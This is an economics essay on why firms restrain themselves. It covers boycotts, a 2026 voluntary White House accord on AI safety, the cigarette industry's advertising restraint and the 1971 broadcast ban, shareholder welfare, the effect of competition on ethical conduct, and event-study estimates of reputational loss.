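Once a boycott has started, it can last a long time even though both sides are losing money. Suppose the boycott costs the company 2 a month and the campaigners 1 a month. If the company gave in, it would lose 12 and the campaigners would gain 6. If each side thinks there is a one-in-six chance that the other will give up next month, neither has a clear reason to stop. The company pays 2 for a one-in-six chance of avoiding the loss of 12, and the campaigners pay 1 for a one-in-six chance of gaining 6.

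In *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad added a regulator to the contest between firms that can restrain themselves and campaigners who can boycott them. In their model, who benefits depends on whether the regulator is active. If the regulator is inactive, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which helps campaigners and hurts firms. If the regulator is active, firms restrain themselves to avoid a law, which helps firms and hurts campaigners, who might have got more from the law.

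Egorov and Harstad also find that voluntary restraint saves the government the cost of regulating but can delay change, because a regulator may wait to see whether the firm will act by itself. They argue that their model fits the contrast between the United States, with more activism and voluntary restraint, and Europe, with more regulation. This is weak support, because the two differ in many other ways. The model still gives campaigners a reason to be more suspicious of a firm's concessions when a strict law has a real chance of passing.

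### The White House accord on AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed a one-page accord on advanced AI. Under its four commitments, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking, have an internal team check that its controls work, have an outside auditor assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord set no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January, but have not agreed on a date by which the auditors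 must finish.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who reportedly drafted the accord, defended it as a start that the whole industry could accept. Its text says that the steps may later become law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered. Safety advocates object that a moral obligation cannot be enforced, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes Alex Pascal, head of the Berkman Klein Center, an internet research institute, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap, since Trump opposes federal legislation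 and Congress is deadlocked. Firms facing such a weak threat are likely to promise little that could cost them much. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, reports that Microsoft and Amazon sent leaders to the White House lunch but did not sign. If the accord delays a law, they will benefit without having made any of its commitments.

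## Restraint that softens competition between rivals

Rivals can gain by jointly limiting what they do, even when no law or boycott threatens them. If they advertise mainly to take customers from one another, they can all stop and save the money. Customers might not notice, or they might lose something they valued.

### Why rivals might keep an agreement

In the advertising game, two firms earn 10 each if neither advertises and 6 each if both do. A firm that advertises alone earns 12, and its rival earns 3. If they play only once, both advertise.

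Suppose instead that they play every year, and each follows a simple rule. It holds back until the other advertises, and from then on it advertises every year. A firm that keeps holding back earns 10 a year, which is worth 10/(1 − δ) today. A firm that breaks ranks earns 12 this year and 6 in every later year, which is worth 12 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as profitable when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 12 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

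Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 12 − 6δ, so δ must be at least 1/3. The threshold is low because a firm that abandons restraint gains an extra 2 once and then loses 4 a year. A δ of 1/3 corresponds to an interest rate of 200% a year, so almost any firm should be patient enough.

Each firm's threat to retaliate is also credible, because once its rival advertises every year, it earns 6 by advertising too and only 3 by holding back. Patience makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each firm expects the other to advertise, both will keep advertising forever, however low the interest rate.

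Restraint is harder to sustain when retaliation is slow. A rival may need time to notice a breach or prepare its own campaign. If retaliation takes n years to begin, the firm that broke the restraint earns 12 a year until then, and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 1/3.

| Years before the rival responds | Lowest δ that sustains restraint | Highest interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 200% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 73% |
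| 5 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 12% |

Restraint is also harder to sustain with more firms, because one national campaign can win customers from every rival at once. Suppose a campaign still costs 4 but brings in 6 from each of the other firms, and each firm still earns 6 if all advertise. With N firms, a lone advertiser earns 6N, so δ must be at least (6N − 10)/(6N − 6). That is 2/3 for three firms and 0.87 for six. Six firms would hold back only at interest rates below about 15%, or below about 7% if retaliation took two years.

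A firm outside the agreement can cause it to collapse. In the two-firm example, suppose an outsider takes 2 a year from each member that holds back, but nothing from a member that advertises. Restraint then earns each member 8 instead of 10, and δ has to be at least 2/3. If the outsider takes 4, restraint earns each member only 6, the same as if everyone advertised, and the agreement fails however patient the members are.

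### The ads that frightened smokers

Six companies made nearly all American cigarettes from the 1930s onwards. According to Doron's *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned*, they competed mainly through advertising because a profit of around one and a half cents a pack left little room for price cuts. An industry like that has a lot to gain from advertising less, but restraint is fairly hard to sustain among six firms.

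For decades cigarette companies promised fewer coughs and sore throats, with slogans such as "Not a cough in a carload", and this reminded smokers of the ones they had. Then in 1950 and 1952 careful studies linked smoking to lung cancer, and some companies began to address the fear of cancer in their advertising. Lorillard launched Kent, a brand with a powerful filter, and showed television viewers the dark residue that smoke left on it. Philip Morris promised a cigarette that "takes the fear out of smoking".

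The trade press thought this advertising was madness. Cigarette sales per person fell by 2.8% in 1953 and 6.1% in 1954, and commentators widely blamed the ads for much of the drop. Calfee (1985), in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*, points out that sales fell by only 3.5% in 1964, when the Surgeon General's report made a much stronger case against smoking. This comparison suggests that the ads contributed to the earlier drop, but smokers in 1953 were hearing about the cancer risk for almost the first time, and that might have frightened many of them even without Lorillard's ads.

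Calfee, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, explains the apparent madness of fear advertising by looking at who bought the ads. The smaller companies ran them, while the two largest, American Tobacco and Reynolds, which together had 59% of the market, avoided them altogether.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a campaign scares 10% of all smokers into quitting and then persuades 4% of the rivals' remaining customers to switch brands. A company that starts with 6 of every 100 smokers loses 0.6 and wins about 3.4, while one that starts with 30 loses 3 and wins about 2.5. The small company gains even though the campaign shrinks the industry, because its rivals bear nearly all of the loss.

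The actual results are consistent with this. Brown and Williamson, which had 6% of the market and depended heavily on filter brands, was the only one of the six whose sales rose in 1954. Philip Morris once tried gentler ads, but its sales faltered and it went back to fear-based ads. Business Week wrote in 1953 that "no one will put his guns on the table until the others do."

### Who stopped the fear advertising

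Cigarette manufacturers cut back on health claims within a year, and by the summer of 1954 the trade press had noticed a sharp fall in health advertising. In September the FTC began meeting the manufacturers about new guidelines that would bar health claims without scientific proof, and it published them a year later. By then almost all cigarette ads were about taste, and sales had recovered.

Solow (2001), in *Exorcising the Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past*, used industry documents and an analysis of the ads to argue that the companies ended the episode by colluding, although the usual account credits the FTC. The timing supports Solow's argument, because the ads were already disappearing when the FTC called its meetings.

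It is hard to see why nearly all the companies would have separately stopped running the ads in the same few months. The ads had backfired mainly on the industry as a whole, and a small company could still gain by running them while its rivals stopped. Some companies may nonetheless have decided on their own that the ads had backfired.

The FTC may still have helped. Calfee names Brown and Williamson as the last holdout in late 1954, as one would expect of the company gaining most from health fears. The guidelines gave the others a public standard to hold it to. They went further than the FTC could then legally enforce without long court cases, but most of the companies already wanted to follow them, so little enforcement was needed. Business Week thought the agency was relying on the industry's own worry about cancer to get compliance.

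### The contest over tar

In 1957 the magazines Consumer Reports and Reader's Digest published measurements of the tar and nicotine in each cigarette brand. The measurements showed that many filter cigarettes delivered as much as unfiltered ones, or more. Tobacco companies quickly made weaker cigarettes and advertised the numbers, as in "Today's Marlboro — 22% less tar". Average nicotine per cigarette fell from about 3.0 milligrams in 1955 to 1.8 in 1959.

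Sales per person rose during this contest, whereas the fear advertising shrank the market. But the contest was expensive, with advertising budgets at record levels, and it threatened the two largest companies, which did not advertise tar figures.

The FTC ended the competition over tar figures. Late in 1959 it told the cigarette companies that it would treat any tar figure as a health claim and demand proof that less tar made smokers healthier, which would have required studies lasting many years. In February 1960 all six companies agreed to stop advertising tar and nicotine, though Brown and Williamson again resisted. Observers expected Reynolds and American Tobacco to gain and the sellers of new low-tar brands to lose. An industry spokesman told the New York Times that the agreement would make things "a lot easier on the cigaret business".

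Smokers lost a source of information, and the companies had much less reason to improve their filters. When Reader's Digest tested filter cigarettes again in 1963, it found about the same tar and nicotine levels as two years earlier. Doron notes that people who switch to weaker cigarettes may smoke more of them to get the same nicotine, so it is less clear how much smokers' health suffered.

The companies then put the same limit into their own advertising code, which took effect in 1965. In 1966 the FTC reversed its position and decided that smokers should see tar figures. Two companies soon left the code to advertise them, even though many in the industry still thought such ads hurt everybody. Calfee concludes that the companies could rarely make these agreements last without government support. The code is the clearest evidence for this, because the companies had been tempted to break ranks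 all along and the main change was in the FTC's position.

### The offer to leave television

In January 1967 a young lawyer, John Banzhaf, complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, that stations were presenting only the attractive side of smoking. In June the FCC agreed, ruling that its "fairness doctrine", which required stations to present both sides of controversial issues, obliged any station that ran cigarette ads to give "a significant amount of time" to the case against smoking (Klebe 1979, *Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health*). A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 1968.

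The FCC let each station decide exactly how much free airtime to give anti-smoking messages. *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking* puts the ratio at one anti-smoking message for every four cigarette ads, and Doron values the airtime at $50 million a year. Americans smoked 549 billion cigarettes in 1967 and 529 billion in 1969.

Suppose that after the ruling, each campaign triggers enough anti-smoking messages to cost both firms 1. If both advertise, each earns 4 instead of 6. If only one does, it earns 11 and its rival earns 2. Each firm still does better by advertising, whatever the other does, but stopping together would now raise each firm's earnings by 6 instead of 4. The discount factor they need to sustain this restraint falls from 1/3 to 1/7.

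Regulators were also moving to restrict cigarette advertising. In February 1969 the FCC proposed to ban cigarette ads from radio and television. In May the FTC announced that it was considering a rule requiring every cigarette ad, in any medium, to carry a warning that smoking may cause death from cancer and other diseases. A 1965 law that had prevented such rules was due to expire that summer, but in June the House of Representatives passed a bill that would in effect have extended it.

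In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that the nine American cigarette manufacturers would take all their ads off radio and television at the end of that year if broadcasters released them from their contracts, and by September 1970 in any case. In return they wanted protection from antitrust law, because rivals who stop advertising together risk prosecution for restraining trade. Time's *Tobacco*, a news report from that month, called the offer a nearly unconditional surrender.

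Congress required the companies to stop broadcasting advertisements, rather than simply permitting them to. The Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 April 1970, banned cigarette advertising on radio and television after 1 January 1971.

Once the ban became law, the companies were obeying it rather than restraining themselves. They had shown restraint earlier, when they offered to leave television some months sooner than the law would require. Cullman had asked for legislation that would allow a joint withdrawal, which is not quite the same as asking for a prohibition. Doron goes further and argues that the industry deliberately "captured" the regulation. The evidence shows that the companies wanted to leave television and expected to gain by it, but there is less evidence that they wanted a law to keep them off.

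The cigarette companies had little reason to object to a law, though. A law binds all of them, including any founded later. No company has to watch for breaches or threaten to retaliate, so it no longer matters how patient the companies are. The act also postponed the FTC's plans and stopped the states from imposing stricter rules on cigarette advertising.

### Three reasons to leave

The companies stood to save a great deal of money, since cigarette ads earned broadcasters about $225 million a year. According to Doron, the stockbroker Smith, Barney and Company estimated in 1968 that a broadcasting ban would have raised that year's earnings per share by about 25% at Reynolds and by more than 60% at Lorillard and at Liggett and Myers. These were forecasts, but they may help explain why the industry could agree this time, since the smaller companies, which had usually broken ranks, had the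 most to gain in proportion to their size.

Savings alone can't explain the timing. The companies could have saved money by leaving television together in 1960 or 1965, but they didn't offer to. Antitrust law may have deterred them. But by 1969, regulators were so keen to get the ads off the air that both agencies promised to drop their own proposals if the industry's plan worked.

That points to the second explanation, pressure from regulators, which the companies tried to pre-empt. If the FCC was going to ban the ads anyway, the companies gave up little by offering to withdraw them, and they could hope to avoid the FTC's death warnings.

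The third explanation is that the tobacco companies wanted to get away from the anti-smoking messages. Judge Skelly Wright made this argument in 1971, when six companies that owned radio stations challenged the ban. Gasch (1971) wrote the opinion upholding the ban in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell*, and Wright dissented. He argued that each tobacco company feared losing customers to its rivals if it stopped advertising alone, yet every dollar the companies spent on broadcast advertising put more anti-smoking messages on the air. If they all left the air together, stations would no longer have to run the messages, and the companies could advertise in newspapers and magazines, where nobody had a right of reply.

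How quickly the companies wanted to stop advertising helps distinguish pressure from escape as their motive. If they were merely giving in to regulators, they would have tried to keep their ads for as long as possible. But they seem to have been in a hurry, since they turned down both the broadcasters' plan to phase the ads out over several years and a date in 1971 proposed by the FTC. They might have hurried just to settle matters before the regulators acted, but they also went to court for airtime to answer the anti-smoking messages that would remain, and lost in a 1971 decision written by Judge Butzner.

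Escape is therefore the best of the three explanations for how quickly the companies wanted to leave, and the FCC's proposal probably helps explain the timing of their offer. Both explanations would be weaker if the ads had been bringing in new smokers. The companies said they were not, and a Philip Morris executive said in 1971 that television advertising was only ever meant to switch people between brands. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Gallet (1999), in *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior*, also found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after the ban.

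Wright's strongest evidence rests on a wrong date. He noted that smoking began to rise again as soon as the ads and most of the messages went off the air, which he placed in January 1970, but the law took effect a year later. Americans smoked 536 billion cigarettes in 1970, up from 529 billion the year before, while both the ads and the messages were still running. Their disappearance therefore cannot have started the recovery, though it may have contributed to it. Doron reports that sales grew by an average of 2.5% a year in the five years after the ban. *Cigarette Demand, Structural Change, and Advertising Bans*, which covers several countries from 1970 to 1995, also did not show that advertising bans reduce total smoking.

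### Why the share-price studies disagree

If the ban made the companies richer, their share prices should have risen on the news. Researchers disagree about whether they did. Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, tested the effect of the ban and got results that conflicted with an earlier study. Wooster and Gallet (2005), in *Settling the Smoke*, examined five companies' shares around 23 dates between 1964 and 1971 and estimated that the industry lost about $1.5 billion. But that figure covers all the anti-smoking policies of the period, including the warning labels, so we can't tell from it whether the broadcasting ban helped or hurt shareholders.

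Lamdin stresses that the results of such tests depend heavily on their design. Suppose, for example, that a cigarette company is worth 100. In February the FCC proposes harsh rules that would cost it 10, and investors think the rules have an even chance of taking effect, so the company's value falls to 95. In July the industry offers a deal that is certain to go through and will cost the company only 4, so its value rises to 96. A researcher who looks only at July finds that the deal made shareholders richer by 1, while one who starts in February finds that they lost 4. Both have measured correctly, but the first compares the deal with the threat of regulation and the second with being left alone.

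The news also came out in stages, from the FCC's proposal to the president's signature 14 months later. Investors who had already guessed what Congress would do had no reason to react when Congress acted.

Studies of competition disagree for a different reason: they measure different things. Gallet found that advertising had stimulated competition among the companies before the ban. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers were more likely to stick with their usual brand after the ban, which suggests weaker competition. It also found that demand had become more sensitive to price, which suggests stronger competition. Both findings can be true, because a smoker who no longer sees commercials for other brands has less reason to try one but may still react when the price goes up.

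### Where the money went

Robert Walker, the chairman of American Brands, correctly predicted in 1969 that "the battleground for cigarette sales will probably switch to other media". In *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, Qi (2011) used company records made public through lawsuits against the industry and found that advertising spending dropped sharply after the ban on broadcast advertising but passed its earlier level within five years.

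Doron seems to contradict this. In Doron's figures, spending fell by $80 million in 1971 and was well below its 1964–71 average over the next five years. Both accounts can be true if Doron took those five years together, because spending that drops from 100 to 70 and then climbs to 105 by the fifth year will probably average less than 100. The accounts would still differ on how much the companies saved in the end, and Qi had the better records.

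The advertising game suggests why the savings didn't last. Suppose two firms can no longer use television, but a magazine campaign costs 4 and wins 6 from a rival that doesn't run one. Each firm then has the same reason to advertise in magazines that it had for advertising on television, so both do, and each earns 6 again. The savings last only if advertising in the remaining channels wins less than it costs.

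In 1971 print may have come close to that. The 1986 study found that demand responded less to advertising once companies could no longer advertise on television and radio, so in a simple one-period calculation they should have gone on spending less. Qi built a model in which companies plan their advertising over many years and react to one another. In the published version, *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, this rivalry accounts for 74% of the rise in spending after the ban. Learning accounts for the other 26%, presumably because the companies got better at selling cigarettes without television.

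An agreement that closes one channel but leaves others open is a poor way to save on advertising, even when a law enforces it perfectly. The television advertising ban gave cigarette companies two longer-lasting benefits. Magazines did not have to print replies to cigarette ads, and a new company could hardly launch a national brand without television.

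## Restraint as a choice of values over profit

Some restraint may never pay for itself. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Zingales, 2019) quotes Ed Stack, the head of the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods, on a decision about selling guns: "I don't really care what the financial implication is". If Stack meant it, profit does not explain the decision.

Owners and managers pay extra for free-range chicken and electric cars in their private lives, and it isn't obvious why they should stop caring about such things at work. Economists still tend to suspect a hidden payoff when a firm appears to put its values above profit.

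Forest Reinhardt, Robert Stavins and Richard Vietor organised their 2008 survey, *Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens*, around four questions: whether the law allows firms to sacrifice profit for the public good, whether firms can do so and survive, whether they actually do, and whether they should.

### Whose good deed it is

Bénabou and Tirole (2010), in *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility*, distinguish three reasons for a firm to behave better than the law requires.

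A firm that restrains itself may simply be taking a longer view of profit. Boards often judge managers on recent results, which tempts them to skimp on safety or break promises to workers and leave the firm to bear the costs later. Resisting that temptation corrects a mistake, and even owners who care only about profit would want the firm to do it.

Customers, workers or investors may also want the firm to do good on their behalf and be willing to pay for it. Coffee drinkers could send money to the people who picked the beans, but it is far easier to pay the coffee company a little more to pass on to them. And if people want a factory to stop polluting, only the firm that runs it can make that change.

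Managers may also be spending the owners' money on their own principles. Between 1992 and 2002 the American conglomerate Tyco gave $35 million to charities chosen by its chief executive, Dennis Kozlowski, including $4.5 million for travelling exhibitions by a museum on whose board he sat. A manager can likewise turn down a profitable product on principle. Milton Friedman objected in 1970 that managers should do good with their own money.

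Bénabou and Tirole expect responsible conduct and profit to go together in the first two cases and to conflict in the third. The cases also suggest different reactions from investors and different breaking points:

| Reason for restraint | Who pays | Share price on unexpected news of it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run profit | Nobody, in the end | Rises | A change in what is profitable |
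| Others' wishes | Customers, workers or investors | Holds steady or rises | They stop paying |
| Managers' principles | The owners | Falls | New managers, or owners who object |

A rising share price doesn't prove that restraint is profitable. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year and investors want a 5% return, so it is worth 2,000. It then gives up 5 a year in profit to restrain itself. If investors like this enough to accept a 4.5% return, the firm is worth 95/0.045, or about 2,111, even though its profit has fallen. If they still want 5%, it is worth 1,900. Anyone who buys at that price earns 5%, so a researcher who looks only at later returns will miss the sacrifice.

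### When shareholders would rather earn less

Managers who restrain a firm on principle may be doing what its owners want. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) gives the example of a company that can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution damage to other people. A shareholder with 1% of the company gives up $0.50 by voting for the clean method and prevents $0.60 of damage. She will vote for it if she cares about a dollar of harm to strangers at least five-sixths as much as a dollar of her own.

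Friedman would have the company make the $150 and let shareholders spend the extra $50 on good causes. That works for charity, because shareholders can give as cheaply as the company can. It fails if repairing the damage would cost shareholders $60 when the company could have avoided it for $50. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders who dislike this could donate their dividends to gun control, but it might be more effective for Walmart not to sell the magazines.

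The law mostly allows such choices, though managers sometimes deny it. When Martin Shkreli's company Turing raised the price of the drug Daraprim about fifty-fold, Shkreli said he had a legal duty to maximise shareholders' returns. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong and that he could safely have kept the price down by pointing to the damage a rise would do to Turing's reputation.

Takeovers are a greater threat to a clean company. Hart and Zingales assume that people mind harm only when they feel responsible for it. Suppose a bidder who plans to pollute offers $120 for the clean company and will pay less to anyone who holds out. Each small shareholder knows that her decision will almost certainly not change the outcome, so she sells, even if she would have voted against pollution. The bidder makes $30, because the company is worth $150 when it pollutes. Nobody profits from the opposite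 bid, because a buyer would have to pay $150 for a polluting company that would be worth only $100 after it was cleaned up.

Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift". They think it has weakened in the United States, where takeover defences now force most bidders to win a shareholder vote first. It still implies that companies with many small shareholders will restrain themselves less than those shareholders would choose if asked.

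People seem to avoid learning how their choices affect others. In an experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues that Bénabou and Tirole describe, participants could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, participants didn't know what the stranger would get but could find out for free. Half chose not to know and took the $6.

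### Whether competition drives scruples out

A firm that may sacrifice profit still has to survive. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, treats ethical conduct as something that owners buy more of when they are richer. On this view, competition can spread child labour without anyone becoming greedier. A shoemaker may not want to employ children, but if its competitors do, their costs fall, which lowers the price of shoes and the shoemaker's income. If it can no longer break even, it has to hire children too or close. Even if it still makes some profit, it becomes less willing to spend that profit on its principles.

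Shleifer therefore expects campaigners to have more success with Nike, whose famous name earns it extra profit, than with firms that barely break even. He doubts that customers will solve the problem, because most want cheap shoes. He hopes that competition makes societies richer and that richer people will pay more for ethical conduct.

In *The morality of markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2024) find that, under certain conditions, the strength of competition does not affect how ethically a profitable firm behaves.

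Some patients want antibiotics for a cold, though the drugs won't help them and overuse breeds resistant bacteria. Suppose patients would pay 3 more for a visit to a doctor who prescribes on demand. A doctor who refuses can keep the same patients by charging 3 less, so refusing costs her 3 a visit whether the town has two clinics or twenty. If preventing the harm is worth 4 a visit to her, she will refuse in either case.

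In the model, two effects of having twenty clinics cancel exactly. Patients can leave more easily, but competition also pushes down fees, so the doctor loses less when a patient goes.

The working-paper version, Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), identifies three assumptions behind the result. The doctor's concern and the cost of good conduct must both grow in proportion to the number of patients affected, and the doctor must be free to change her fee.

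Suppose instead that the government fixes the fee, and she makes a profit of 20 on each of her 100 patients. With few clinics nearby, refusing to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics loses her 5 patients and 100 in profit. She values sparing the other 95 the drugs at 380, so she refuses. With many clinics nearby, refusing loses her 25 patients and 500 in profit, and she values sparing the other 75 at only 300. She starts prescribing, reasoning that the 25 would have got antibiotics elsewhere anyway.

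When prices are fixed, competition makes conduct worse if customers want the harmful thing and better if they dislike it, since a firm can't use a discount to win back customers who object. Vehicle emissions tests are an example of the first case, because drivers want their cars to pass and many American states cap the fee. The Dish's *Competition And Corruption* (2012) quotes research that found garages appeared to cheat more when they were at greater risk of losing customers to rivals. Cheating is illegal, so an honest garage isn't practising self-restraint, but it faces the same pressure as a firm that is.

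The result also changes if the owner cares about following a rule rather than how many people it protects. Suppose the owner of the photograph service, which could make 4 a year from each customer's data, would give up at most 1,000 a year to be able to say that the firm never sells any. The owner will keep the rule with 200 customers, when it costs 800, and drop it with 400, when it costs 1,600. Competition therefore makes such an owner more likely to keep the rule if new firms leave each firm with fewer customers, and less likely if it makes each firm larger.

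Laboratory experiments give some support to Dewatripont and Tirole. In one by Björn Bartling and colleagues, sellers set their own prices and chose between a clean product and a cheaper one that harmed outsiders. More competition did not make them care less about the harm. Armin Falk and colleagues tested the excuse that someone else will cause the harm anyway. People could give up €10 to save a mouse, and many more kept the money when the mouse would survive only if seven others gave up theirs too.

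### One careful firm with wide and thin margins

The photograph service shows where Shleifer's argument differs from Dewatripont and Tirole's. Storing a customer's photographs costs a firm 10 a year, or 6 after subtracting what it earns from selling the customer's data. Suppose customers can't tell whether a firm sells their data, so the price is the same either way.

One possible owner would give up as much as 5 units of profit to protect each customer, however rich or poor the firm is. Another would give up at most a third of what the firm could earn.

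| Price | Profit per customer if the firm protects data | Profit if it sells data | Owner who would give up 5 | Owner who would give up a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 14 | Protects | Protects |
| 11 | 1 | 5 | Protects | Sells |
| 9 | −1 | 3 | Cannot afford full protection | Sells |

When the price is 20, both owners protect their customers' data. When the price is 11, protection still costs 4 per customer. The first owner, the one in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, still thinks it is worth the money, since that model leaves out any effect of income on conscience. The second owner, who is closer to Shleifer's, sells the data because the firm no longer earns enough.

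Which kind of owner is more realistic probably depends on the firm. A family that lives on the profits of one factory will feel a drop in its margins, while an investor with shares in 500 companies will hardly notice a drop at one of them. Shleifer's argument therefore seems weaker for large public companies than for small private ones.

At a price of 9, even the first owner's firm would lose 1 on every customer it fully protected, and few lenders will fund that indefinitely. It could break even by selling a quarter of the data. At a price of 8 it would have to sell half, and at 6 all of it. Dewatripont and Tirole call this a race to the "ethical bottom". When competition is intense enough, the most scrupulous firms behave like the least scrupulous profit-making one. Customers' own values still matter under such competition, though. If customers could see which firms sold their data and would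 pay 4 more for privacy, the careful firm could still charge 10.

*The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025) puts much more weight on this danger, and argues that competition helps less ethical suppliers push out highly ethical ones. I think the two papers disagree more about which firms matter than about the model. If a few unusually principled firms account for most of the restraint, competition could remove much of it even while leaving ordinary firms unchanged.

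The owner might also close the firm. Hart and Zingales point out that shareholders may become more willing to give up dirty profit once the price is too low for clean production to be profitable. At a price of 11, refusing to sell data costs the firm 4 per customer. At 9, the firm would lose money without selling data, so the alternative is to shut down, which costs only 3 per customer. But closing doesn't protect the customers if they then move to a firm that sells their data.

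### How to tell conviction from patience

A firm with wide margins can better afford to act on its principles, but it also has more to lose by betraying its customers. A principled firm and one that cares only about its reputation should therefore both behave well when margins are wide. Finding that responsible firms are more profitable doesn't settle whether restraint raises profits, because profitable firms may be better able to afford restraint.

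Managers' statements about their motives are weak evidence of whether they chose values over profit. A chief executive who claims not to care about money may win customers by saying so, and one who really doesn't care may tell shareholders that restraint is good for business. Many executives probably believe both that they don't care about money and that restraint is good for business.

Restraint is better evidence of a firm's values when nobody can see it. Bénabou and Tirole discuss firms that pay managers bonuses for reducing pollution. If a firm advertises the bonuses to its shareholders, it is probably responding to what the shareholders want, but if it keeps them confidential, the managers more likely have their own reasons. Among individuals, at least, hidden generosity is rare, and anonymous gifts make up no more than about 1% of donations.

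A firm's conduct in its last year of business can also help show whether its restraint came from values or the pursuit of profit, because by then only a principled firm still has a reason to hold back.

A change of owner offers another test, because the customers and competitors stay the same. Dewatripont and Tirole cite research by Atul Gupta and colleagues, who estimated that when private equity firms bought American nursing homes, the short-term death rate of Medicare patients rose by 10%. Nursing staff and compliance with standards also declined. This suggests that the previous owners had refrained from something profitable. But private equity firms usually plan to sell within a few years, so the earlier owners may have held back to protect long-term profit rather than out of principle.

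The clearest evidence that an owner puts values over profit would be refusing a bid far above what the firm could ever earn under its present policy, as when a forest's owner won't sell to a company that would cut down the trees. Hart and Zingales explain why this will seldom happen at a company with thousands of small shareholders, who may each sell even if most of them dislike the buyer's plans. A founder or family with a controlling stake can refuse, but must give up the money.

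## Whether customers and investors reward restraint

Few owners will give up profit indefinitely, so most firms will restrain themselves only if customers or investors reward them for it. A firm that betrays its customers should lose the premium they paid because they trusted it, so its market value should fall by more than any fine. Economists have measured such falls since the 1980s, but they have much less evidence on what a firm gains by restraining itself.

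### How to put a price on a lost reputation

When investors learn that a company has mistreated people, they sell its shares for several reasons. Researchers take the fall in the company's market value, subtract the part due to reasons they can put a figure on, and call the rest the reputational loss.

Suppose a company worth 1,000 spills chemicals into a river. Its shares fall by 5% on a day when the whole market falls by 2%. If they normally move in step with the market, the abnormal return is −3%, a loss of 30. The company will pay a fine of 4, damages of 6 to people downstream and 8 for remediation, which means cleaning up the river. Then

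reputational loss = 30 − 4 − 6 − 8 = 12.

The 12 is what investors expect the company to lose because customers will leave, suppliers will demand stricter terms or lenders will charge more.

The remainder also includes anything the researcher forgot to subtract. If the company had been saving 5 by handling chemicals carelessly and now has to stop, investors will lower their valuation for that too, even if nobody trusts the company less. The method measures only what investors expected at the time, and they may have been wrong about how customers would react.

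### What false accounts cost

The largest losses come from deceiving investors. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 cases that American authorities brought over false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Courts and regulators took an average of $23.5 million from each firm, but the firms with enough data to study lost an average of 38% of their market value on the days news of the misconduct came out.

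Part of that fall only corrected a share price that the false accounts had inflated, so the economists subtracted it along with the legal penalties. For a company worth 100 before the news, their averages work out like this:

| Part of the loss | Share of the total | Loss to a company worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of the inflated price | 24.5% | 9.3 |
| Expected legal penalties | 8.8% | 3.3 |
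| Lost reputation | 66.6% | 25.3 |

Firms lost over 7.5 times as much from damage to their reputations as from legal penalties. The reputational loss was larger at firms that relied heavily on unwritten promises, as the premium model predicts.

The true losses may have been even larger, because many firms left the stock exchange before their cases ended and 34% filed for bankruptcy. But a firm that fakes its accounts is often hiding a failing business. If the news made investors doubt the business as well as the managers' honesty, some of the loss attributed to reputation was due to the firm's poor prospects.

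American cases are also hard to measure because they last more than four years on average. Investors hear about an investigation, then charges, then private lawsuits, and researchers have to add up the price movements that follow each.

### What British regulators announced only once

Until about 2011, Britain's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange normally kept an investigation secret until they had settled on a penalty, so investors learned the whole story on the day it was announced. Shareholders there almost never sued. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) started with 341 such announcements from 2001 to 2011. They removed cases against individuals and unlisted firms, cases where the news had leaked, and cases where other news could have moved the share price, which left 40 announcements.

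In 26 of the 40 cases, the firm had harmed its own customers or investors, for instance by selling unsuitable mortgage products. In the other 14, it had harmed third parties (people who did not trade with it), for instance by breaking anti-money-laundering rules.

| Average, as a share of the firm's value | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Change in market value over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
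| Fines and compensation | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Change left over, attributed to reputation | −2.31% | +0.43% |

Firms that harmed their customers or investors lost about seven times as much in reputation as they had to pay. Those that harmed third parties suffered no measurable loss of reputation, although their fines were larger on average, at 0.19% of firm value compared with 0.13% for the first group.

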